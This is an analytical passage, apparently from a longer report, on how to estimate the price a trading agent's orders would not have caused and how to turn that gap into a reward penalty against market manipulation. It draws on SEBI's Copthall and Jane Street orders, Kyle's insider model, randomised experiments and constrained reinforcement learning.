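The price of a comparable asset reflects the day's news without the designer having to list it. The usual procedure is to choose a related asset and a period in which the agent was inactive, measure how the two prices normally move together, and use that relationship to predict the price on the day in question:

predicted return = a + b × return on the comparable asset.

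Suppose the example share usually moves 1.2 times as much as an index of similar companies, with *a* equal to zero. On the day of the manipulation the index rises by 1%, so the benchmark is $101.20. If the share closes at $111.20, the gap is $10. The method needs no information about the agent's orders, so it can pick up effects that an impact model omits, including the reactions of other traders.

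Estimating the price from a comparable asset assumes that the past relationship between the asset and the share still holds, that the agent did not affect the asset, and that nothing else affected only the share. The last assumption is rarely true. If the prediction is typically wrong by 1%, or about $1, a gap of $10 is easy to see, but the 20-cent impact of an order for 1% of the day's volume is not. An agent that sent no orders would still face an average absolute gap of about 80 cents. At $10,000 per dollar of gap, it would be charged about $8,000 a day on average. If the company announced good results and its shares rose by $5 while the index did not move, the charge would be $50,000.

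Benchmarks built from comparable assets have opposite sources of error from the subtraction method, which never penalizes an idle agent but misses any effect its formula omits. Comparable assets can also help fit an impact model. If they explain enough of the day's movement to cut the noise from 200 to 100 basis points, the designer needs only a quarter as many orders.

Experts in legal disputes often use a method called difference-in-differences, which combines a comparable asset with a period the suspect trading didn't affect. If the share normally rises $0.50 more than a similar share in the last ten minutes of trading, but rises $9.50 more on the day in question, the estimated effect is $9. End and colleagues, economic consultants, recommend such comparisons to separate one participant's effect on the price from the effects of news and index fund purchases.

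A poorly chosen comparison can bias the estimate. Trading naturally concentrates around the time when a reference price is set, so an ordinary hour earlier in the day may be a poor guide to the closing minutes. Traders may also respond to the manipulated share by buying the comparable one. If the two prices normally move one for one and this buying raises the comparable share's price by 30% as much, the estimated effect will be 30% too low.

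Comparing prices to detect manipulation works best when economic theory predicts that manipulation will separate the two prices and ordinary news will not. In 1989 the Italian firm Ferruzzi held a very large position in soybean futures on the Chicago Board of Trade, and the exchange ordered it to reduce the position. Someone who corners a futures market makes a commodity scarce at one place and time, because traders who owe delivery there must buy on the cornerer's terms, whereas news about the harvest tends to affect soybeans everywhere. In *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets* (2004), Craig Pirrong therefore compared Chicago prices during the episode with prices at other places and for later delivery, and found the distortions that a corner would produce.

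SEBI used a simple version for the Sensex auction. The Nifty, an index of 50 large Indian shares, takes its prices from a different exchange, and it closed 0.16% lower that day. SEBI applied the same fall to the Sensex's previous close of 77,966 and got about 77,840. The actual close was 240 points higher, at 78,080. As a benchmark, 77,840 is an estimate of the close without Copthall's alleged manipulation, though Outlook Money's *Sensex Closing Auction Manipulation Explained* (2026) describes it as SEBI's estimate of the "fair" close.

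At each of three index levels, Copthall had bought as many call options as it had sold put options. Each such pair gains one rupee for every point by which the index closes higher. There were 123,400 pairs, so SEBI calculated the gain as

123,400 × 240 = ₹29.6 million.

This is the charge from the first section, with the weight λ equal to the number of contracts. SEBI puts the cost of the share purchases at ₹5.7 million. Business Today's *CAS case* (2026) relayed a report in August that Copthall did not plan to appeal for now and would probably argue that any breach was technical.

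Each point of error in the benchmark changes the result by ₹123,400. Rounding the Nifty's fall to two decimal places could account for 4 points. If the daily returns on the two indices usually differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the typical error would be 78 points, or ₹9.6 million. The Sensex's level just before the auction, 77,830, gives some support to SEBI's figure, which is only 10 points away. But traders who saw the Sensex rising may have bought the same shares on the other exchange, which would have raised the Nifty and made the gap look too small.

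SEBI did not use 77,840 to calculate Mansi's gain. It counted the entire ₹7.2 million Mansi received for selling its existing put options, because they would have expired worthless at the actual close of 78,080. At 77,840, the same options would have paid ₹9.6 million, more than Mansi received. The two calculations are compatible, since each removes one firm's alleged manipulation and keeps the other's. But whether Mansi gained by selling early depends on whether the counterfactual market includes Copthall's purchases.

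### The Jane Street order

In an earlier and much larger case, SEBI tried to attribute price movements to individual trades by the American trading firm Jane Street. In an interim order of 3 July 2025, it accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. SEBI put the unlawful gains at about ₹48.4 billion and temporarily barred the firm from trading in India, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). It lifted the bar after the firm deposited that amount.

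SEBI alleges that the firm used a two-part strategy. In the first part, between 9:15 and 11:46 a.m., it bought bank shares and futures on them, often bidding above the last traded price (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Its trades frequently exceeded 20% of the value traded in several of the shares. It also built an options position that would gain from a fall in the index. In the second part, SEBI says, it sold the shares and futures as the index declined.

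On 17 January 2024, one of the days SEBI examined closely, the index rose 1.3%, from 46,574 at the open to a morning high of 47,177. Jane Street bought $500 million of shares and futures that day, according to Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*. Mondaq's *SEBI's Interim Order Against Jane Street* puts Jane Street's net profit for the day at ₹7.35 billion, after losses on shares and futures.

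SEBI measured Jane Street's influence by comparing the price of each trade with that of the trade before it, then adding up these changes separately for Jane Street's trades and everyone else's. Mondaq reports that Jane Street's total was consistently positive in the morning across several of the index's largest shares.

All traders' totals add up to the actual change in price, but the individual totals can be misleading. Suppose the best bid stays at $99.98 and the best ask at $100.02, while one firm's purchases at the ask alternate with other people's sales at the bid. Each purchase raises the last trade price by $0.04, and each sale lowers it by $0.04. After 1,000 of each, the firm's total is +$40, everyone else's is −$40, and the price is where it started. Subtracting the firm's $40 from a $100 price would give a meaningless benchmark of $60. The measure shows who was buying aggressively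 while others sold, which is relevant evidence, but it doesn't estimate what the price would have been without those buyers.

Comparing the shares with a related asset, options, can lead to a different conclusion about the same morning. The trade magazine article *More than arb* reports that when the market opened, option prices implied an index more than 500 points, or 1.1%, above the underlying shares. If the options were priced correctly, the shares opened too low, and most of the 603-point rise could have been a correction that Jane Street only sped up. If optimistic buyers had pushed option prices too high, the options are a poor benchmark and the shares had no such gap to close. Choosing between these explanations requires an independent reason to trust one of the markets.

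Buying cheap shares and selling expensive options on them is ordinary arbitrage, but it normally requires the two sides to be about equal. SEBI says Jane Street's options position was much larger than its trading in the underlying index. The firm told SEBI in August 2024 that it had traded to manage its delta, which is how much its position gains or loses when the index moves by a point. Global Trading reports that SEBI called these statements "bland" and that the firm disputes the order's findings.

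The dispute has since moved to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. Jane Street told the tribunal in September 2026 that surveillance reports had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). It denied the allegation again in October (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*).

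The firm also wants SEBI's order logs, with the time, price, quantity and counterparty of each order. SEBI replied that it had already supplied the information it relied on, and that counterparties were irrelevant because it did not allege collusion. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on this request, which concerns access to data, not the prices themselves. The data matter to any counterfactual because without other traders' orders the firm cannot repeat SEBI's attribution or reconstruct the order book to test another explanation.

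### Sending or withholding orders at random

An experiment needs neither a model of other traders nor a comparable asset. Each time the agent decides on an order, the designer in effect tosses a coin. On heads the agent sends the order, and on tails it does not. The designer records the price at a fixed time in both cases, and the estimated effect is

average price change with the order − average price change without it.

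The coin flip is independent of the news and the agent's forecasts, so it solves the problem of trades that anticipate price moves. Good news that would have lifted the price anyway lifts both averages equally.

The experiment needs a larger sample. If n coin tosses decide which orders to withhold, so that about half are withheld, the difference between the two average prices has a standard error of 2 × noise / √n. With 200 basis points of daily noise, detecting an impact of 20 basis points at two standard errors takes 1,600 trading days, four times the 400 in the previous section. Measuring over a shorter period greatly reduces the sample needed. If the agent completes the order in ten minutes and the designer measures the price at the end, the noise is about 32 basis points, assuming a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The square-root law still predicts an impact of 20, so about 41 tosses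 would be enough. That would measure the immediate effect but provide little information about how long it lasts.

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Colin Camerer reduced the noise by comparing pairs of horses. At racetracks where the odds depend on how much people have bet on each horse, he chose two horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one, then cancelled the bet before the race. The other horse served as the comparison. The bets visibly moved the odds until he cancelled them. They also tended slightly to attract other people's money, but the net effect after cancellation was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Some bettors apparently took the large bet as information and followed it, while others bet the other way.

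Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi found more persistent effects in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The researchers made random trades in 817 markets and recorded prices every hour. The trades' effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. They were weaker in markets with more traders, more trading volume or an outside source of probability estimates.

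These results differ, so an estimate from one market may not hold in another. A cancelled bet is closer to a spoofer's order than to a completed purchase, and a horse race is decided quickly, whereas some predictions stay open for months. A heavily traded share probably resembles the busier prediction markets more than the quiet ones, but neither experiment studied such a share.

Long-lasting effects also change what a daily coin toss measures. If Monday's purchase still affects Tuesday's price, it does so whether Tuesday's toss is heads or tails. Comparing heads days with tails days therefore measures the effect of one more order on top of the agent's earlier ones, as the stepwise baseline does. To estimate the price after a month without the agent, the designer would have to switch it off for randomly chosen whole months, which would give at most twelve observations a year from each market.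 Rasooly and Rozzi could use hundreds of separate markets, but an agent that trades only one company's shares has one market.

Even a perfect experiment measures the average gap, not the gap on a given day, because the agent either sends the order or withholds it that day and only one of the two prices is observed. Suppose buying 5,000 shares raises the price by $20 when the market is quiet and has no effect when it is busy, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The experiment correctly finds an average effect of $10, but penalizing the agent for a $10 gap would be wrong every day. The designer can estimate the effect separately for quiet and busy days, but each extra category leaves fewer days in each sample, and days within a category will still differ.

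The estimate also depends on which orders the designer randomises. Purchases sent at random times show the average effect of buying at those times, but the agent may prefer to trade when prices are easy to move. If the designer instead withholds a random selection of the orders the agent has chosen, the experiment measures the average effect on the occasions the charge is meant to cover. That estimate applies to the agent's current policy and may become outdated as training changes the policy.

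Withholding is also safer legally. A researcher who buys 5,000 shares in a real closing auction to see how far the price moves is trading to move the price. As the second section explained, this can count as attempted manipulation in the United States even if the price never becomes artificial, and the European provisions do not mention intent. The Indian rules quoted in SEBI's auction order prohibit "influencing or manipulating the reference price". A scientific purpose might count in the researcher's favour, but people on the other side of contracts settled that day would still lose money from a higher close.

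If the agent instead holds back half of the orders it had a genuine reason to send, the experiment adds no trades to the market, but the agent's owner loses the profit from those orders or, like the pension fund, has to buy the shares later. The experiment is harder to justify for an agent suspected of manipulation, because the only orders worth testing may be ones that its designer should not allow it to send even half the time.

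## Why the price without the agent is not the true value

Even if a recomputed auction gave the designer the exact agent-free price, the designer would know how far the agent had moved the price but not whether the agent had made it more or less accurate. The agent-free price leaves out whatever the agent knew and still reflects other traders' mistakes.

### An informed trader in the example market

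*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) presents the standard model of this problem. In the model, an insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, and uninformed traders buy and sell it at random. Competing market makers see only the total of their orders and set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

To match the example market, let the share's value have an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $4, and let uninformed net purchases have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Suppose the market makers raise the price by $0.002 for each share bought net. An insider who knows that the share is worth $106 and buys x shares can expect a profit of

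(106 − 100 − 0.002x) × x,

which is largest at 1,500 shares. In general, the insider buys 250 shares for each dollar by which the value exceeds $100. The insider's purchases therefore have a standard deviation of 250 × 4 = 1,000 shares, the same as the uninformed purchases. When the market makers see total purchases of 1,000 shares, their best guess is that half came from the insider. An insider who buys 500 shares must think the share is worth $102, so the market makers raise the price by $2. That is the $0.002 per share assumed at the start, so the two sides' strategies are consistent.

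The insider's 1,500 shares raise the expected price to $103 and earn an expected $4,500. An uninformed trader who buys 1,500 shares also raises it to $103.

| Buyer of 1,500 shares | Value | Pricing error without the buyer | Pricing error with the buyer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | $106 | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Trader with no information | $100 | $0 | $3 | $3 |

The gap is $3 for both traders, although the insider halved the pricing error and the other trader created one. At $10,000 per dollar of gap, each would be charged $30,000. The market makers cannot tell the two cases apart either, since $103 is the right price when an unknown buyer orders 1,500 shares. The cases differ in what the buyer knew, which does not appear in that day's orders or prices.

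Across the share's possible values, the insider's trading halves the variance of the value given the price, so the typical pricing error falls from $4 to about $2.83. On a particular day, however, uninformed purchases could push the price too high, and the insider's purchases could push it higher still. If the share is worth $106, the insider's purchases make the price less accurate only when uninformed traders buy more than 2,250 shares, which happens about 1% of the time.

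Kyle also extends the model to continuous trading, where the insider buys gradually and the price reflects all the private information by the end. The price finishes at $106 and the gap averages $6. The charge is twice as large as in the single auction, even though the final price equals the true value.

Donier and Bouchaud object that models like Kyle's cannot reproduce the square-root law, and that a few representative traders are a poor model of a real market. The square-root law would change the size of the gap, but it would not help separate the two buyers as long as the market responds to their anonymous orders in the same way.

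The price without the agent is easy to confuse with the true value because some models make them equal. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learning market maker and a learning trader who can drift into persistent overpricing. It defines the fundamental price as the path that the same random shocks would have produced without price impact. This is reasonable in that model, where all news arrives through the shocks and trades carry no information. In Kyle's market, the same definition would count the insider's purchase as overpricing of about 3%, even though the share is still $3 below its true value. The court's finding that DRW's bids brought the settlement price closer to the contract's value suggests that such cases also occur in real markets.

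### Charging only for moves away from value

The obvious repair is to charge the agent only for making the pricing error larger:

charge = weight × (|observed price − value| − |agent-free price − value|),

or zero if the result is negative. The insider would pay nothing and the uninformed buyer would still pay $30,000. In a simulated market this is easy to compute. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, for example, generate the fundamental value as a random path and give some of their learning market makers an estimate of it with a chosen amount of noise.

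In a real market, the designer would have to estimate the value. For a move from $100 to $103, the charge depends on whether the value is above or below $101.50, the midpoint of the two prices. If the estimate is right on average but typically wrong by $20, it will fall below $101.50 in 41% of cases when the true value is $106 and in 53% when it is $100, so the insider would be charged almost as often as the uninformed buyer.

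An error of $20 may be too low an estimate. In *Noise*, the economist Fischer Black (1986) suggested calling a market efficient if the price is between half and twice the value. By that standard, a price of $100 is acceptable for a share worth anything between $50 and $200. Black thought almost all markets met the standard at least 90% of the time. He admitted that the factor of two was arbitrary, and wrote that since all estimates of value are noisy, "we can never know how far away price is from value".

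Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues (2017) tried to test the remark in *Black was right*, using prices of stock indices, bonds, currencies and commodities, some going back to about 1800. Price moves tended to continue over periods of up to about two years and to reverse over longer ones. A simple model fitted to this pattern implied that prices typically differed from value by a factor of about 1.5, although the researchers caution against taking the exact figure seriously. They used the long-run trend in prices as their measure of value, so the result supports Black only if value stays close to that trend.

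*Co-existence of Trend and Value in Financial Markets* (2018) treats value as a hidden quantity and infers it from the price history. Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025) improved the method in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model*. They model investors who trade towards value, trend followers, and noise traders, who trade for any other reason. They estimate that noise traders cause price volatility about 4 to 14 times as large as the volatility of value, depending on the type of asset, and that prices take roughly two to five years to return towards value.

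These estimates depend on what the model assumes about value. Kurth and colleagues point out that one could fit the data perfectly by assuming that value always equals price. They rule this out by assuming that the long-run drift of value changes smoothly. Even then, the volatility of value was hard to determine with their procedure, so they estimated a single ratio for each type of asset. They left individual company shares for later work.

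There is also evidence that ordinary buying can move prices a lot. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* estimates that investing $1 in the US stock market raises its total market capitalization by about $5. If so, the agent-free price already includes large effects from other people's purchases, and there is no reason to expect it to be close to the true value.

### Waiting to see whether the price falls back

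A designer who cannot observe value could watch the price after the agent buys. If the purchase carried information, the price should stay near its new level or rise further; otherwise, it should fall back.

Gomes and Waelbroeck (2015), in *Is market impact a measure of the information value of trades?*, tested this on institutional trades, about a quarter of which were labelled as made for cash-flow reasons, like the pension fund's in the example market. During execution, these orders moved prices much as the others did, as one would expect if the market cannot tell them apart. Ten days later, according to the survey *Market Impact* (2022), about two thirds of the impact remained for the informed orders and close to none for the uninformed, cash-flow ones. However, the "informed" group was simply the rest of the orders, which *Market impacts and the life cycle of investors orders* (2014)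 describes as mostly portfolio rebalancing.

The test needs a large sample unless the price move is large, because a $100 share with 2% daily volatility typically moves about $6.30 over ten days anyway. The table shows how many separate ten-day periods it takes to distinguish a complete reversal from none at two standard errors.

| Price move | Ten-day periods needed | Time required with one share |
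|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 1 month |
| $3 | 18 | 9 months |
| $0.20 | 4,000 | 160 years |

The manipulator who raises the close by $10 would soon stand out. Small distortions would take longer to detect, and testing for a partial reversal would take even longer.

Even a very large sample may not settle how much price impact lasts. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, followed about 8 million metaorders in US shares. About two thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the first day and about a third after 50 days. One curve fitted to the data levelled off at 42% of the first day's closing impact, and another at zero, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

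A price may also stay up because someone keeps buying. An earlier paper with the same title, *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues, 2014), used 1.6 million of CFM's metaorders and the daily forecasts behind them. In the raw data, the price stayed near the level at which CFM had traded. After the researchers removed the effects of CFM's other orders and its forecasts, the impact faded almost to zero in about ten days. Most of the difference came from the other orders. *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) similarly finds that isolated orders lose far more of their impact than orders that coincide with other people's trading in the same direction. A manipulator that keeps buying until the test ends could therefore look informed.

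The test can also fail an agent whose forecast was right. CFM's forecasts looked 10 to 100 days ahead, so they had little effect on prices in the first ten days. Brokmann and colleagues argue that calling a trade "informed" means little without a time horizon. If an agent buys because it expects good news in three months, most of its price impact may disappear within ten days, and a ten-day test would treat the purchase as uninformed.

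Recent evidence suggests that the size of the reversal may not separate the two kinds of order. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, Barone and Lillo (2026) studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can publicly announce a large order before carrying it out. Announcing should appeal mainly to traders without urgent private information, because it shows others what they are doing. By the time they finished, announced orders had moved the price by 11.3 basis points and unannounced ones by 16.4. After a further period three times as long as the order had taken, announced orders kept 74% of their impact and unannounced ones 71%, a difference well within the margin of error. The market may have allowed for the announced orders' lower information content while they were trading, which would leave no extra reversal afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers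 did not know why anyone was trading.

Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades in prediction markets are more direct evidence, because their effects on prices lasted. A designer who relied on price reversals to identify uninformed trades in those markets could have mistaken random purchases for informed ones.

### Valuation models and averages of models

A valuation model gives an immediate answer. For a company share, a common textbook formula is

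value = next year's dividend / (required return − dividend growth rate).

A dividend of $5, a required return of 8% and growth of 3% a year give a value of $100, while growth of 3.3% gives about $106. An error of 0.3 percentage points in a growth forecast that extends indefinitely is enough to confuse the uninformed buyer's market with the insider's. The model might still show that a price of $300 is far too high, or work well for a contract whose payments depend closely on another traded price.

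Black suggests estimating a company's value by multiplying its earnings by a suitable price-earnings ratio. He thinks this estimate is noisy too, but that it may be useful because some traders ignore earnings, so it contains information missing from the price. Choosing the ratio is hard, and Black warns that shares that look cheap by this measure can do worse than comparable shares for years.

Statistical models avoid forecasting dividends, but the modeler must decide which part of the price is an error. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) estimates a standing pricing error from daily prices and defines the fundamental as the price minus that error. It then replays the same shocks with a feedback loop in the model switched off. When the loop is left at its measured strength, the replay reproduces the observed returns almost exactly. This check confirms that the program works, but a wrong model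 could also pass it if its errors and shocks were calculated to add up to the observed price.

Kurth and colleagues estimate value in two ways, once from past prices alone and once from past and later prices together. Only the first estimate is available when the agent trades. The second uses more information, but if prices take two to five years to return to value, the designer may have to wait years for the relevant data.

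Averaging several models reduces errors that they do not share. If each is typically wrong by 20% and the errors are independent, the average of four is wrong by 10%. Reducing the error to 1.5%, roughly the distance from $100 to the dividing line at $101.50, would take 178 models. Real models often use the same earnings forecasts and interest rates, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the error of the average never falls below 14%, however many models the designer adds. A manipulated price can also raise the estimates of all the models that use recent market prices.

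The designer could instead penalize the agent only when it moves the price away from every model's estimate of value. Suppose three models estimate the share's value at $92, $97 and $111. A move from $100 to $103 is away from the first two estimates but towards the third, so the agent would receive no penalty. This rule would rarely penalize honest traders, but it would let a manipulator move the price freely between the lowest and highest estimates.

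### Contracts whose value is later revealed

Some contracts eventually settle at a known value, such as a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The designer can wait for the result and check whether the agent moved the price towards it.

The outcome of a single contract is weak evidence of whether the agent improved the price. Suppose the agent raises the price from $0.50 to $0.60 because it knows the probability is 60%. The event still fails to happen 40% of the time, and the agent then appears to have made the price worse. A fair score has to average over many contracts, and how the designer measures the error also matters.

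With absolute errors, the agent's move to $0.60 improves the score by 0.10 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.10 if not, for an average improvement of 0.02. Raising the price to $0.90 would improve the score by 0.08 on average, so this score rewards an agent for pushing the price far beyond the true probability. Squared errors avoid this problem, because the move to $0.60 improves the score by 0.01 on average and the move to $0.90 worsens it by 0.08. If the true probability had been 50%, the move to $0.60 would have worsened the score by 0.01 on average. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 at two standard errors takes about 400 contracts with unrelated outcomes. An active agent might trade that many in a year, but the results of long-dated contracts could arrive long after training has ended.

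Expiring futures also have a final payoff, but it is usually a market price, such as the price of wheat on the settlement date, and not a fundamental value. If the agent can influence that price, its manipulation can pass the check meant to catch it. Suppose the trader in the example market buys some of its contracts early, raising their price from $100 to $105, and then pushes the closing price of the share to $110. The early purchases then look like a good forecast when judged by the final payoff.

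News can also arrive between the trade and the payoff. At 2% daily volatility, three months of ordinary changes typically move a $100 contract by about $16. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* models a related difficulty, in which the value keeps changing while the insider trades and a public announcement at an unpredictable time reveals its current value. An agent that was right about the value on Monday may therefore look wrong after an announcement on Friday. An ordinary share has no expiry date, although a cash takeover or a liquidation can provide a final payoff.

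### Whether it is enough to be right on average

A court has to reach the right answer about one defendant. A training procedure adjusts an agent over thousands of trades, so a designer could reply that individual charges may be wrong if the average is right. This reply is stronger than it may seem, provided that the charge uses squared errors. The change in squared error is

(observed price − value)² − (agent-free price − value)² = gap × (observed price + agent-free price − 2 × value).

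The value appears only once on the right-hand side and is not squared, so errors in the designer's estimates of it cancel over many trades if the estimates are too high as often and by as much as they are too low. For the move from $100 to $103, the result is −27 when the value is $106 and +9 when it is $100. If the estimates are typically wrong by $20, a single result is off by about 120, but the average over 400 independent trades is typically off by only 6.

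The cancellation works only if the designer adds to the agent's reward when the result is negative. If the designer replaces negative results with zero, the insider's average charge rises from 0 to about 36, and the uninformed buyer's rises from 9 to about 53. Most of each charge then comes from noise in the estimates.

Rewarding the agent for reducing the estimated squared error creates another problem, because the agent gains by moving the price towards the designer's opinion of the share's value. Suppose the share is worth $100 and trades at $100, but the model values it at $95. If the agent sells 1,000 shares and pushes the price down to $98, the estimated squared error falls from 25 to 9. The agent receives a credit of 16 for moving the price $2 away from the true value.

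Charging each trade separately penalizes a manipulation however good the rest of the agent's record is. For example, a purchase that lifts an accurate price from $100 to $110 scores +100 and reduces the agent's reward by 100 units. If the designer instead judged the whole record and exempted an agent whose trades usually improve prices, four informed trades like the insider's would earn a combined credit of 108, enough to offset that purchase.

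The reply also requires the errors to be independent of one another and of the agent's choices. Prediction markets come closest to meeting the first condition when their events are unrelated, because each contract has its own outcome. A valuation error for a single company's share may last for years, so a thousand trades in one year may all contain the same error. If the estimate stays $10 too low throughout training, the insider's average result for the move to $103 is +33 instead of −27, and the agent learns not to make the purchase that would have improved the price.

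## Writing the penalty into the reward

Since estimates of true value are too inaccurate to justify exempting individual trades, most versions of the charge depend only on the gap. The designer still has to decide how the charge grows with the gap. Two traders from the earlier sections help compare the options. The manipulator has 10,000 contracts and buys 5,000 shares if there is no charge. The informed trader knows the shares are worth $106 and buys 1,500. An ideal charge would cut the manipulator's purchase to zero and leave the informed trader's unchanged. Unless stated otherwise, the benchmark is exact and market makers keep raising the price by $0.002 per share.

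### Squaring the gap

Suppose the agent loses $500 for each squared dollar of gap. Buying q shares opens a gap of 0.002q dollars, so the charge is 500 × (0.002q)² = 0.002q², and the rewards are

manipulator: 20q − 0.002q² − 0.002q²,

informed trader: 6q − 0.002q² − 0.002q².

The first term is the gain from the contracts or the information, the second is the cost of the trader's own price impact, and the third is the charge. The charge equals the impact cost, so adding it doubles the quadratic term. A reward of aq − bq² is largest at q = a/(2b), so doubling b halves the best purchase for both traders, to 2,500 and 750 shares.

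With any other weight w, both purchases shrink by the factor 1/(1 + 0.002w). A weight of 4,500 reduces them to a tenth, or 500 and 150 shares. No weight reduces one trader's purchase by a larger proportion than the other's, because the charge does not depend on why they buy.

At a weight of 500, the manipulator still raises the closing price to $105 and costs the other side of the contracts $50,000. The informed trader moves the price only $1.50 towards its true value instead of $3. In Kyle's model, market makers would eventually respond to the smaller informed orders by cutting the price impact to about $0.0018 per share. The informed trader would then buy more shares, about 900, but the manipulator would also buy more, about 2,700.

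### Absolute gaps and thresholds

If the agent instead loses w dollars for each dollar of absolute gap, the best purchases are

manipulator: (10,000 − w) / 2,

informed trader: (3,000 − w) / 2,

or zero if the result is negative. The charge now takes the same number of shares off both purchases, so the smaller one disappears first. At a weight of 3,000, the informed trader stops buying and the manipulator still buys 3,500 shares. Stopping the manipulator takes a weight of 10,000, at which nobody would trade on information unless the price was wrong by more than $20. A squared charge can never stop the manipulator completely, because it charges almost nothing for the first few shares.

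Errors in the benchmark also affect the two forms differently. Suppose the benchmark comes from comparable assets and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 basis points, or 20 cents on a $100 share. An agent that doesn't move the price then has an average absolute gap of √(2/π) × 20, or about 16 basis points. At $10,000 per dollar of gap, its penalty averages about $1,600 a day.

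The errors also weaken the penalty for small manipulations. If the agent moves the price by 10 cents, the average measured gap rises only from 16 cents to 18, because the errors often offset the move. The manipulator's best purchase is then about 200 shares instead of zero. If the penalty uses the squared gap instead, an error unrelated to the agent's trades adds a constant to the average charge. At a weight of 500, the constant is 500 × 0.2² = $20 a day. It doesn't affect what the agent learns, because the agent pays it whatever it does.

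A threshold protects idle agents more directly. If the designer ignores gaps under $1, errors of 20 cents will almost never trigger a charge. But a manipulator can then buy 500 shares without a penalty and earn $9,500 at each settlement. With 100,000 contracts, it would earn $99,500 from the same 500 shares, so a threshold set in dollars of price allows more profit from manipulation as the position grows.

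### A limit on the gap

The designer could also forbid gaps above $1 and let the agent maximise profit within that limit. Both traders would then buy 500 shares. A large enough charge above a $1 threshold would have the same result, but a limit specifies the outcome directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a weight only sets the rate at which a model may trade a requirement against performance. Finding a weight that produces the required level can take many training runs. It took seven in one of their examples, which required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero. They also point out that lowering a weight can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from $1 to $3 is a visible decision.

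A common way to enforce a limit is to adjust the weight during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (gap − $1),

or zero if the result is negative. With a step size of 500 and a starting weight of zero, the manipulator's gap is $10 in the first round, $5.50 in the second and $3.25 in the third. The weight approaches 9,000, at which the best purchase is 500 shares. For the informed trader, it approaches 2,000. The procedure finds the right weight for each trader without trial and error, but it cannot tell which of them deserves the limit.

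The limit should apply to every settlement, not to the average. Suppose a contract pays $50,000 if the share closes at $105 or higher. To push the price to $105, the agent has to buy 2,500 shares and lose $12,500 on them, which leaves a profit of $37,500. With a fixed penalty weight below 7,500, the agent manipulates every day, and with a higher weight it never does. But if the limit is an average gap of $1, the most profitable permitted policy is to manipulate one day in five.

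No fixed weight produces that policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty with an agent that has to divide its time between several places. In the paper's solution, the weight keeps changing after training and the agent observes it, so the agent switches between behaviours and meets the requirement on average. That is useful for a patrolling robot, but a trading agent would alternate between manipulating the price and leaving it alone.

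Their guarantee also assumes that some policy can keep the average gap strictly below the limit. With 20-basis-point errors in the benchmark, even an idle agent has an average absolute gap of 16 cents. If the designer set the limit at 10 cents, the penalty weight would rise indefinitely.

### Valuing linked holdings at the benchmark

The manipulator wants a higher close only because of the contracts. The designer can therefore leave the price move alone and value the contracts in the reward at the price benchmark instead of the observed close. The shares still count at the price the agent paid and at their eventual value.

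With a correct benchmark, the contracts contribute the same amount however many shares the manipulator buys. Only the loss on the shares, −0.002q², still depends on the purchase, so the best purchase is zero. The informed trader has no contracts to revalue, so it still buys 1,500 shares and keeps its expected profit of $4,500.

Algebraically, this is still a charge on the gap:

10,000 × price benchmark = 10,000 × observed price − 10,000 × gap.

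The weight equals the number of contracts, as in the first section, but it now comes from the agent's own records and is zero if the agent has no contracts.

The gap is also signed, which matters when an agent has both contracts and information. Suppose the manipulator learns that the shares are worth only $94. Under a plain profit reward, the first shares bought still gain more through the contracts than they lose, so the manipulator buys 3,500 shares and raises the price to $107, further above their true value. With revaluation, the manipulator sells 1,500 shares and moves the price to $97, closer to the true value. The reward cancels the loss that this sale causes on the contracts, whereas a charge on the absolute gap would penalise the sale.

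The idea comes from accounting. Firms usually value their holdings at the current market price, a practice called marking to market. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, point out that this price applies only to a very small sale, since selling more would push it down. They propose using the average price the owner could expect from selling the whole position. Under the square-root law, this gives

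value = market price × shares × (1 − ⅔ × I),

where I is the proportional fall in the price by the end of the sale. The factor is two thirds because the earlier shares sell for more than the last one. For a position equal to ten days' trading volume in a share with 2% daily volatility, and with the law's coefficient Y equal to 1, I is 6.3% and the discount is 4.2%.

Caccioli and colleagues were mainly concerned with investors who borrow. Suppose a fund buys 5,000 shares in many small steps, with linear permanent impact, and pays an average of $105 as the price climbs from $100 to $110. At the market price, the fund has a profit of $25,000, but selling the shares in the same way would push the price back down and bring in an average of only $105 each, the same as the fund paid. Webster (2022), in *How Price Impact Distorts Accounting P&L*, revisited the proposal using a model in which impact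 fades. In that model, marking to the midpoint mechanically inflates profit, and the artificial part either shrinks over time or disappears when the trader sells.

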